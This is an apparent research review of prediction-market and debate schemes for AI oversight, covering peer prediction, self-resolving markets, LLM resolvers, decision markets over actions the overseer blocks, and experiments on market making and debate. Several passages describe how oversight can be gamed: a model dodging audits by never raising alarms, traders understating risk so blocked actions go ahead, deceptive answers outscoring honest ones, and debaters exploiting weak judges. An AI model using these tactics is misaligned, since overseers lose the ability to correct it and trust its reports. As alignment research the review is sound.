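When a question takes years to settle, its market price can differ from what traders believe. Suppose a trader thinks a claim about the next ten years has an 80 per cent chance of settling as Yes, and could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. A contract that pays a dollar on Yes is then worth 54 cents today instead of 80, and one that pays a dollar on No is worth about 14 cents instead of 20. If the two prices always add up to a dollar, the trader has no reason to buy either contract while Yes costs between 54 and 86 cents.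 The price of Yes could stay at 60 cents even if every trader put the chance at 80 per cent.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulated markets with ten traders, all instances of GPT-5.2. In pilot runs, traders with a low tolerance for risk put most or all of their 10,000 dollars into other investments. The author dropped them from the main experiment, so its results cover only traders willing to take part. Training has a more basic difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a question until the question settles.

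Sometimes the outcome is observed but the forecaster can't be paid. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. The firm can pay the forecaster only if it survives, so the forecaster does best by reporting a probability of zero. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem.

### Asking a judge or an expert

A judge can settle a question quickly, but may have to decide what the question means. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public before July 2025. Trading exceeded $200 million. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set. Holders of the UMA token,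 who judged the dispute, voted No. More evidence would not have helped, because everyone could see what he was wearing and traders were betting on how the token holders would interpret the word "suit".

With a random audit, an expert investigates a small share of the questions and the developer pays only on those. Lehmann notes that honesty remains optimal. If the chance of an audit is 5 per cent, the expected payment for every possible report is 5 per cent of what it would be if settlement were guaranteed, so the best report stays the same. For example, a sponsor could collect honest forecasts on whether ten scientific studies will replicate, as long as there is a chance that somebody will repeat at least one of them.

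Auditing only some questions weakens the incentive. In the earlier LMSR example, the honest trader expected to earn 19.3 dollars and could justify spending up to 50 dollars on research. If an expert audits one question in twenty, these amounts fall to 96 cents and 2.50 dollars. Raising b from 100 to 2,000 restores them, but the trader then risks losing 1,833 dollars on an audited question. The choice of which questions to audit also has to be independent of the reports. If the expert checks only alarming reports, a model can avoid audits by never raising an alarm.

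### Paying for agreement

When nobody can find out the answer, a sponsor can still compare what different people report. *Peer prediction* schemes pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. The simplest scheme pays two people if they give the same answer. This rewards guessing what most people would answer, so expert knowledge goes unused. Lehmann gives the example of two players labelling a picture of a lynx. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write only "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

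*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) avoids this by comparing each trader with someone who knows more.

1. The market opens at a price that everyone knows.
2. A trader with some private information reads all earlier reports and states a probability, which becomes the new price. Each trader reports only once.
3. After every report, the market ends with a fixed probability α.
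4. The last k traders, including the final one, receive a flat fee.
5. Every earlier trader receives a score against the final report.

Write pₜ for a trader's report, pₜ₋₁ for the report before it, and r for the final report. The trader's payoff is

r ln(pₜ/pₜ₋₁) + (1 − r) ln((1 − pₜ)/(1 − pₜ₋₁))

This is Hanson's market scoring rule with b = 1 and settlement at the fraction r. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.167 if the final report is 0.8 and loses 0.172 if it is 0.4.

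The sponsor chooses α according to how many traders it wants. For an average of about 20 scored traders and 5 paid a flat fee, α is 1/25, or 4 per cent, which gives each trader an 18 per cent chance of being among the last five. Traders don't know whether they are among the last five when they report, so they all have a reason to be accurate, including the one whose report settles the market.

### Why honesty can be an equilibrium

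If everyone else reports honestly, a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it expects the final report to be 0.7 on average, because the trader can't predict which way later information will move the price. The log score then makes 0.7 the best report, as it would with an observed outcome. But later traders learn from the report, so a lie can move the settlement.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two traders in a market that opens at 0.5. The first trader's information leads to a belief of 0.49 or, rarely, 0.99. The second trader knows almost nothing, and the market settles on the second trader's report. Suppose the first trader believes 0.49. If the first trader reports 0.49, the second stays close to it and the first earns almost nothing. If the first trader reports 0.99 instead, the second believes it and reports about the same, and the first earns about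 0.64.

The flat fee for the last k traders removes this opportunity by ensuring that the final report draws on at least k pieces of information that a scored trader has not seen, which gradually outweigh a lie. If each trader's information points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, then by the paper's formula 45 later traders are enough to prevent a lie from shifting the expected final report by more than one percentage point. At 60 per cent accuracy, it takes 149. Fewer are needed to make honesty the best strategy, because a trader whose information can only point to Yes or No has just one believable lie, a large one. A second formula gives k = 6 at either level of accuracy.

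Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if k is large enough, honest reporting is a *strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. This means that a trader who lies while everyone else is honest loses money on average, at any point in the market, given what the earlier reports imply. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Traders are rational and risk-neutral, and know this about one another.
- They have a *common prior*, meaning that they start from the same probabilities, and they know this too.
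- Different private information always leads to different beliefs, so later traders can work out from a report what the trader knew.
- The traders' pieces of information are independent given the truth. Truthful betting in an ordinary LMSR market relies on the same condition.
- Every trader knows at least a little, and no single piece of information is close to decisive.

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If everyone expects the final report to be 0.99 whatever the traders know, each does best by reporting 0.99. Only the first trader earns anything, for moving the price there, so this equilibrium is less attractive than honesty. Traders could also all report the opposite of what they believe, such as 0.1 when they believe 0.9. With an opening price of 0.5, this pays exactly as well as honesty, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that traders would coordinate on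 it.

### Could copies of one model take part?

Copies of one model should satisfy the common-prior assumption better than people do, because they have the same beliefs until they see different evidence. But their errors may not be independent. Suppose a market opens at 50 per cent and five traders each have information that is right 70 per cent of the time, all of it pointing to Yes. If their errors are independent, the probability of Yes is 98.6 per cent. If all five read the same document and drew the same conclusion, it is only 70 per cent. Traders who wrongly assumed independence would still push the price to 98.6 per cent. The final trader, another copy, would confirm that price, and the market would pay them for a shared mistake. Copies that understood the overlap would stop at 70 per cent, but the final report would then add no new information for checking the first.

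A developer could vary the evidence more by giving each copy a different part of the company's records, but every copy might still misread an accounting rule in the same way. The earlier pair of facts about the official's brother also fails the condition, even if the readers make no mistakes. Copies might also reverse their reports together more easily than strangers would, because whatever leads one copy to adopt a convention could lead the others to adopt it too.

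### Tests on people and language models

Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing their market to later work. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 similar mechanisms for payment without ground truth, judged the evidence for their effectiveness "sparse and weak", and does not yet recommend using them. The main reason is their complexity, since a payment rule can't influence people who don't understand it.

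In a 2021 trial whose results Lehmann finds very promising, Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned more for matching the true outcomes, and one earned more for matching the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. People rewarded for matching superforecasters made more accurate forecasts than people with no reward. However, the organisers scored the superforecasters against the true outcomes, so the trial still relied on ground truth. Participants may also have trusted the superforecasters more than themselves. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well people would forecast if equals settled one another's payments.

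In another study in Lehmann's review, people predicted the takings of Australian films and earned more the closer they came to the median prediction. They did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions that the researchers scored against the truth. Those questions may have been easier.

Complexity matters less for a language model, because a developer can train it directly on the score. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did this with a form of peer prediction. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

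ln P(other's answer | own answer) − ln P(other's answer)

An answer that raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.92. The idea is that someone who knows the right answer can often predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

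With three honest copies out of four, however, the score might just reward agreement with the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and by mixing models from different families. The score still separated honest from deceptive answers better with small experts than with larger ones. But in a test with four copies of Llama and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the copies were deceptive. An expert of 360 million parameters did better, giving mixed results only when three of the four copies were deceptive.

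Honest answers can also be wrong. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues explain that even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong label, but that doesn't explain the negative correlation, which means that wrong answers tended to score higher. Average scores followed accuracy closely in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and inversely in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, but the chosen expert would then have to work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

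### Settling on the traders' evidence

Hossain and colleagues settle their market on the evidence that traders submit instead of on anyone's final opinion. Their main example asks which of several language models is best at a task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. The market ends after traders have submitted K pieces. A lottery then picks the winner, and each model's chance is proportional to

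e^(θ/τ)

Here θ is the share of the evidence that supports the model, and τ, the *temperature*, determines how random the lottery is.

Suppose K is 100, model A answers 70 questions correctly and model B answers 50. Model A has an 88 per cent chance of winning if τ is 0.1, but only a 55 per cent chance if τ is 1. The designer may still want the higher temperature, because it limits how much a trader can change the settlement by withholding evidence. The theorem guarantees that a trader who holds ten of the hundred pieces can shift model A's chance by at most 5 percentage points if τ is 1, but by at most 50 points if τ is 0.1.

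Protecting against withholding therefore makes the settlement almost a coin toss, even when one model is clearly better. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the settlement and count the evidence, if traders submit all the evidence they have. To encourage this, the market lowers b as good evidence accumulates. A trader who leaves the price at 0.5 and submits evidence that reduces b from 100 to 90 earns 10 ln 2, or 6.93 dollars, however the market settles.

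They prove that a trader can gain at most a small amount by withholding evidence, and that the designer can make this amount arbitrarily small by raising τ. The proof assumes that traders already have their evidence and cannot invent any. To catch false evidence, Hossain and colleagues propose having a language model check each submission and letting traders stake money on a challenge. The market then depends on the checker to recognise a wrong answer.

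### Language models as resolvers

A language model can also settle a question by reading reports about it and applying the contract's terms. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a thesis from May 2026, tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. Three models from different companies received the same set of up to ten documents for each question. In the first design, each model independently gave an answer and its confidence, then the system took a vote. In the second, each model also read the other two models' reasoning and could revise its answer before the vote.

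| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Independent majority vote | 82.9% |
| Independent vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. Voting helped so little because the models often failed on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. One question asked whether a budget bill would become law and cut at least 800 billion dollars from Medicaid, an American public health insurance programme. The correct answer was Yes. All three models found figures that pointed to a cut of that size, but they answered No because they found no confirmation that the bill had become law. Copies of one model would probably share even more errors.

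Models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two answers, so most of the seven-point gap must have existed before the models read one another's reasoning. These counts don't support the thesis's explanation that the result after discussion was poor because confident models talked others out of correct answers. The thesis also calls one of the three models GPT-5 Nano in the methods and GPT-4o in the results.

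Agreement was more useful for deciding when to ask a person. All three models gave the same answer with high average confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 97.9 per cent of those. On the rest, the majority was right only about 70 per cent of the time. The cut-off for high confidence was the median for these same questions, so it needs testing on new ones.

The test used Kalshi's own settlements as the correct answers, so it covers only questions that somebody could settle. Disputed contracts come closer to the questions that matter for oversight. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket contracts. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the voters' final settlement in 89.6 per cent of cases, and the worst in 71.4 per cent. These figures measure how well a model reproduces a verdict, which is also the task of Hubinger's market maker. A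 model that shared the voters' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. The prompt told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a model that found later reports could have copied the result.

### Actions that the overseer blocks

Some questions stay open because of what the overseer decides. If an AI system proposes an action and the overseer blocks it, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm.

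One approach is a conditional market, in which traders bet on whether the action will do harm and get their money back if the overseer blocks it. Suppose the overseer blocks any action with a price of 10 per cent or more. The price is 30 per cent, b is 100, and the last trader to arrive believes the probability of harm is 12 per cent. If the trader reports 12 per cent, the overseer blocks the action and the trader earns nothing. If the trader reports 9 per cent, the action goes ahead and the trader expects to earn 8.64 dollars, so the trader has an incentive to understate the risk.

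A conditional price can mislead even if every trader is honest. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market that predicts mortality with and without a health programme. Predicted mortality may be higher with the programme, even if the programme works, because governments may adopt it only when many people are dying. In oversight, the error could go the other way. If the overseer also runs a private safety check and approves only actions that pass, traders will expect little harm from approved actions. The price would then be low because of the check, so it would be a poor reason to skip the check.

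*Decision markets* are prediction markets that guide a choice between actions. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary of the theory, the decision-maker has to randomise so that every action has some chance of being chosen. For example, the overseer could reverse 1 per cent of its decisions at random. With that change alone, the honest report would earn 9 cents on average and the false one 8.55 dollars, so the market also has to divide each payment by the probability of the decision that was made. This multiplies payments by 100 when a random reversal lets a blocked action go ahead. The honest report then earns 9.14 dollars on average and the false one 8.64.

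Some of the actions released this way will do real harm. Out of 1,000 blocked actions that each have a 12 per cent chance of doing harm, the overseer would release about ten, and on average about one of those would do harm. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a deleted test file, but not if people could die. A smaller chance of release reduces the harm but requires larger payments. Even at 1 per cent, the honest trader in the example loses 9,163 dollars if the action goes ahead and does harm. A model trained on such payments would learn nothing from most blocked actions and receive a huge reward or penalty from a few.

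An overseer who can't let any dangerous action go ahead must settle the question another way, such as with a simulation, an expert's opinion or a self-resolving market on what would have happened. Srinivasan and colleagues designed self-resolving markets with such causal questions in mind. However, these methods reward traders for predicting the simulation's result, the expert's opinion or the final trader's report, any of which may be wrong about the harm.

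## Experiments on the procedure itself

Neither of the two implementations of the procedure in *AI safety via market making* trained a model. They show what language models do when asked to play market maker and trader, but not whether the training works.

Holmes published the earlier experiment in June 2024 as a notebook (a document that combines code with its output), and left reinforcement learning and weight updates for later. Holmes claimed only a partial demonstration that existing models can fill the roles, and wrote that the work "falls short of evaluating the effectiveness of the proposal". The result is modest but necessary, because training could not begin with a model that could not state a price or respond to an argument.

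### One model in both roles

In 2025, Gho and colleagues ran the exchange of arguments on a much larger scale. They used 16 models: five from OpenAI, seven from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and four from Meta's Llama 3 series. In each trial, the same model played both parts, with a different prompt for each.

1. The market maker reads a yes-or-no question and gives a claim, its reasoning and a price between 0 and 1.
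2. The trader reads all three and writes one sentence meant to move the price as far as possible, up or down.
3. The market maker reads the trader's arguments so far and answers again.
4. The exchange ends when the last three prices lie within 0.2 of one another, or when the market maker has answered ten times.

Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the last answer with that of the first.

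The question in their sample prompt is whether it was morally wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The market maker states a price of 0.0, which represents certainty that it was acceptable. The price can only go up, so a trader that follows its instructions has to argue that it was immoral. At a price of 0.9, an argument can raise the price by at most 0.1 but lower it by as much as 0.9. The trader therefore has a reason to attack any confident answer, right or wrong.

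The stopping rule is loose. It counts successive prices of 0.42, 0.51 and 0.60 as an equilibrium, even though the price has just crossed from No to Yes and is still rising. The last price in these experiments is therefore not necessarily stable in Hubinger's sense.

The experiments used five test sets. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge and reasoning. Scruples contains real dilemmas from online advice forums, so an answer counts as correct if it matches a community's moral verdict. The other two sets come from the ETHICS collection. Commonsense covers basic moral intuitions, and Justice covers fairness.

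### Gains and losses

The table gives the change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points, for seven of the models.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +7.85 | +5.62 | +6.12 | +7.23 | +2.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.47 | +1.64 | −1.18 | +1.71 | −0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.51 | −3.26 | −0.51 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
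| Qwen 14B | +7.72 | +3.94 | +6.89 | +2.83 | +20.08 |
| Qwen 235B | +5.70 | +13.01 | +6.22 | +6.91 | +0.44 |
| Llama 70B | +16.96 | +4.32 | +1.22 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| Llama 8B | −0.64 | +0.34 | +1.34 | −3.46 | +0.39 |

Across all 16 models and five test sets, accuracy rose in 58 cases and fell in 22. Most of the improvement came from the Qwen models, which gained in 33 of 35 cases and by 7.0 points on average. The other two families gained in 25 of 45 cases, by an average of 1.3 points. (The published average for the OpenAI models on ETHICS Justice is −1.00, but this matches the figures only if one leaves out GPT-4.1 nano. With all five models it is −0.31.)

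Gho and colleagues suggest that Qwen did well because its developers trained it to reason step by step. But OpenAI also trained the two GPT-OSS models to reason, and they lost accuracy in eight of ten cases. Gho and colleagues also report that medium-sized models gain the most, because small ones can't follow the arguments and large ones either have little left to correct or stick to their first answer. That fits some of the Qwen results, but Llama 70B had by far the largest gain in its family on TruthfulQA, and Qwen 235B had the largest gain in its family on Scruples.

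Starting accuracy could explain part of the pattern. If the trader always argues against the market maker's current answer, accuracy rises only if the market maker abandons wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Suppose it abandons 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. A model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy gains 12 points and loses 6, so it ends at 66 per cent. A model that starts at 90 per cent gains 3 points and loses 9, so it ends at 84 per cent. The same reactions to arguments would thus make the more accurate model worse, which would be a problem for oversight because the most capable models need it most.

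Gho and colleagues publish neither the starting accuracies nor the number of answers that changed in each direction, so readers can't check this explanation against their data. The missing counts would also help show whether the gains could be due to chance. The TruthfulQA percentages are consistent with a set of 790 questions, in which case GPT-4.1's gain of 2.47 points would be about 20 questions. If the trader prompted 20 corrections and no new errors, the gain is more than four times its standard error. If it prompted 120 corrections and 100 new errors, the gain is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

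The experiment also measures something different from Hubinger's claim. In his procedure, users see the opening price, and training is supposed to move that price to where the arguments would lead. If the training worked perfectly, the last answer would be no better than the first. A gain in the table therefore suggests that an untrained market maker could learn something from the arguments. Where the table shows a loss, training could lower accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS-120B would lose 3 points on Scruples if it were trained to open with the answers it now gives at the end.

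### The claimed advantage over debate

Gho and colleagues write that market making was up to 8 per cent more accurate than debate, but they give no evidence for this. The paper doesn't describe how they ran the debates, who judged them or how many rounds they had, and no table or figure contains a result for debate. The appendices cover only computing time, the prompts for the market maker and trader, and graphs of the gains by model size.

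They concede in their conclusion that debate sometimes produced larger relative gains, while market making had equal or higher accuracy overall, which makes the claim harder to interpret. Both can be true if the two methods started from different accuracies. For example, debate might have raised accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent while market making raised it from 72 to 78. Market making would then finish 8 points ahead, but the lead would come from the first prompt, before either method had begun. Until somebody publishes the debate results, the figure shouldn't count as evidence for either method.

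### What the design leaves out

Gho and colleagues describe their experiments as full cycles of market making, but no model received a payoff. The trader is prompted to move the price, and failing has no consequence for it. So the results can't show whether the payoffs produce honest prices, or whether a trader would split up its evidence to earn more. The paper also uses *myopic* differently from Hubinger, to describe agents that have no access to past information.

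The experiments by Gho and colleagues had no separate judge. The market maker's last answer took the place of the judge's final belief, and the trader, as a copy of the same model, knew nothing that the market maker didn't know. This removes the problem that oversight schemes exist to solve, that the judge is weaker than the models. Gho and colleagues could have included a weaker judge by having the Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters judge arguments from the one with 235 billion.

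The trader's prompt also asks for an argument "without making up information". Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and did not explore deception. They expect converging prices and the market maker's scrutiny of earlier arguments to give some protection against it. The scrutiny might help, but price convergence would not, because a successful lie can hold the price at 0.9 as steadily as a true statement can.

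A simpler explanation for the gains is extra computation. The first answer takes one call to the model, while the last takes between 5 and 19, counting the trader's arguments, and the market maker writes out fresh reasoning each time. A model might correct some of its errors just by answering again. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites a similar case, a finding by Huang and colleagues that debate was no better at reasoning tasks than a majority vote among the same number of responses. Gho and colleagues could have tested for this by asking the market maker to reconsider up to nine times with no trader, or by taking a vote among 19 separate first answers, but they report neither test.

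### The agent score difference

A better experiment would also need a good measure of success. Most experiments on debate report how often the judge is right in the end. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue in their benchmark that this measure can make a useless scheme look good. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so the judge would be right just as often without overseeing anything.

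Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the correct answer, and in the other it argues for a wrong one. Write a for the judge's belief in the correct answer after the first run and b for the judge's belief in the wrong answer after the second. Then

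agent score difference = ln a − ln b

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. The two beliefs don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. Here the judge leans towards believing the lie, but the model still does better by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust both beliefs are 1 and the difference is zero, which is correct because the protocol gives no incentive for honesty.

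Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Stronger models argued before it, some with a calculator, which the judge lacked. For these results, they replaced the logarithm with a version of Brier's rule, which gives twice the gap between the two beliefs, 2(a − b), with a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average gap between the two beliefs |
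|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate gave a much stronger incentive for honesty than consultancy, but only a slightly stronger one than letting the judge decide alone. Extra turns made no significant difference, possibly because the problems were simple. Debate favoured the truth more when the debaters were more persuasive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment demonstrative because it was small and used a single judge. It also relies on models imitating a liar convincingly when a prompt assigns them the wrong answer.

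They did not test market making, though they wrote their software so that others can add new protocols. Anyone adding market making would first have to decide which model's score to compare. The natural choice is to compare the market maker's reward for a true price with its reward for a false one, because the trader has no fixed side and users rely on the market maker. In the earlier example of the misapplied accounting rule, the difference is −1.50, so the payoff favours the false price by a wide margin.

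For fixed prices on either side the calculation is simple. If h is the judge's final belief in the true answer, a market maker that gives the truth 0.95 instead of 0.05 improves its log score by

(2h − 1) × ln 19

This is positive exactly when the judge ends up favouring the truth. So for market making, unlike consultancy, the judge's accuracy after hearing the trader's arguments measures the incentive for honesty. An experimenter can measure it before training anything.

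### Training in related schemes

The method closest to market making that anyone has trained is *prover–estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each of them a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low and breaks down that smaller claim in the same way. The estimator resembles Hubinger's market maker and the prover resembles his trader, except that the prover is rewarded for finding errors in the probabilities rather than for moving them.

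In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both the prover and the estimator on questions about passages of several thousand words. Each role began as a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and stronger commercial models checked the simplest claims. They updated the estimator after each batch of debates to reduce its Brier penalty, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth batch. In runs of up to 100 batches, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its outputs remained close to those of the original model. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, even though the largest trained for 120 batches over four days.

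Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory don't necessarily give a model anything it can learn from. They call the problem structural rather than a matter of scale, but the experiment can't establish this. Because the prover hardly changed, the results provide little evidence of how a prover would behave once it had learned to exploit the estimator's errors. The labels were also noisy, and in a sample transcript, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they came from, and the estimator put nearly all of them close to 0.5. Guan and Hou allow that larger models might provide a better test.

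Hubinger's market maker would have an easier task in one respect, because it needs only one label per question, the judge's final belief, and nobody has to check a chain of smaller claims. But the trader could get stuck just as the prover did. If the market maker barely reacts to arguments, or reacts at random, all of the trader's attempts get about the same average reward, and training has nothing to reinforce.

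Training has gone better in ordinary debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews an experiment in which reinforcement learning with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model giving the feedback), the rewards also come from a weaker model whose weights stay fixed. Market making has not had this type of test.

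Researchers have also trained models on market profits. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites work in which Xiong and colleagues fine-tune a language model directly on trading rewards. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), trained traders learn what an asset is worth and earn the difference between that value and the price a market maker sets from the total of all orders. In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh report preliminary results from letting groups of theorem-proving agents evolve according to their market profits and losses. None of these payoffs rewards a model for predicting what a judge will believe after hearing arguments. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a market maker and a trader on Hubinger's two losses.

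### An experiment on the central claim

Hubinger's procedure is useful for oversight if training makes the market maker's opening price more accurate on questions that the judge can't answer alone. Testing this requires questions whose answers are known but not used in training. Questions about long texts would work if both models can read the text and the judge can't. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did better than consultancy in this arrangement, but short debates without full access to the information didn't help judges on similar questions.

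A preliminary test that takes little compute could show whether stronger traders help the judge at all. It could follow Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, which, instead of training debaters, sampled many solutions to a problem and many critiques of each solution, then selected those that scored best with a weaker judge. Selecting from more samples imitates more training. On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy.

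The full version of that method took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly 500 dollars per question, because it used 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Testing market making should take far fewer calls, because a trader with per-step myopia doesn't look ahead. In each round, the experimenter would sample 50 arguments, ask the market maker for a price after each, and keep the argument that moved the price most. Ten rounds would take 500 arguments and about 500 prices. The judge would then read the ten chosen arguments. If the judge's final belief moves further from the truth as the number of candidates per round grows from 1 to 50, training on that belief will probably do harm.

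If the arguments do help, the experimenter can go on to training. For their own scheme, Guan and Hou advise checking that the labels are consistent, then training only the model that states probabilities, and then letting both models adapt slowly to each other. Their advice applies here too. The experimenter would train several market makers on the same questions, each to predict something different, and compare their opening prices on new questions.

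| What the market maker learns to predict | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | Accuracy at the start |
| The judge's belief without any arguments | The effect of imitating the judge |
| The judge's belief after reading the market maker's own reconsiderations, at equal length | The effect of extra computation |
| The judge's belief after arguments from an untrained trader | The effect of a trader's arguments |
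| The judge's belief after arguments from a trader that learns alongside the market maker | The effect of training the trader |
| The correct answer | The best that training could achieve |

Hubinger's procedure is in the fifth row, and the most important comparison is with the third. If both give equally accurate opening prices, the trader adds nothing that extra computation could not. In Arcadia Alignment's test, giving the model more room to reason accounted for some of the gains from debate but not all, and on formal proofs in Lean the extra reasoning did better than debate. If the fifth row does no better than the fourth, prompting a trader is enough. That would not be surprising, because Arcadia Alignment also found no significant benefit from selecting better critiques once there was a critic.

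The experimenter should compare each price with both the truth and the judge's final belief. If the market maker's prices get closer to the judge's final belief but no closer to the truth, it has learned the judge's mistakes. The experiment should also test debate and consultancy with the same judge and the same amount of computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate and consultancy as sources of training labels. It doesn't require consultants to defend wrong answers, because that would give debate an unfair advantage.

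To test for deception, the experimenter could let the trader invent quotations from the hidden text, once with Hubinger's cross-examination and once without. To test whether the price is really stable, the experimenter could freeze the market maker after training and train a new trader against it. If the old trader can barely move the price but the new one moves it by 0.3, the price was stable only because the old trader had stopped finding good arguments.

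The test would need more questions than most of the experiments above used. Suppose two market makers differ in accuracy by 5 percentage points, and exactly one of them is right on 20 per cent of the questions. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require about 620 new questions. Arcadia Alignment's main results came from 28 questions. The test would also need several training runs, because the results of reinforcement learning can vary from one run to the next.

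A model would have to act as the judge in most of these runs, because people are too slow and expensive. Several judges of different strengths would be better than one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that across four oversight games, every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. The best version of the procedure would then need a smaller trial with human judges. Human and model judges can respond differently to the same type of exchange, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* indicates. A market maker that predicts a small language model well may therefore have learned little about how arguments affect people.

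## Evidence from forecasting markets with human and AI traders

Nobody appears to have trained models on Hubinger's two losses, but people have long traded on events whose outcomes anyone can observe, and researchers have recently let language models do the same. These markets test an easier part of the theory, which is whether a settlement payoff leads to accurate prices when settlement is correct and traders can't influence it.

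### Human markets

Much of the evidence comes from American elections. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* quotes a finding that markets came closer to the result than polls 74 per cent of the time over five presidential elections. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a long-run study in which the Iowa Electronic Markets beat the polls in the large majority of comparisons made more than 100 days before the vote. Polls are a weak benchmark that far ahead, because they measure how people would vote today rather than predicting how they will vote, as market prices do.

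*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Diercks and colleagues (2026), who found that Kalshi's markets predicted US consumer price and GDP figures at least as accurately as professional forecasters did.

A forecast can come closer to the outcome than its rivals and still be badly *calibrated*. Prices are calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the claims priced at 0.60 turn out to be true. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard formula that separates calibration from the rest of the average Brier penalty:

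average penalty = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

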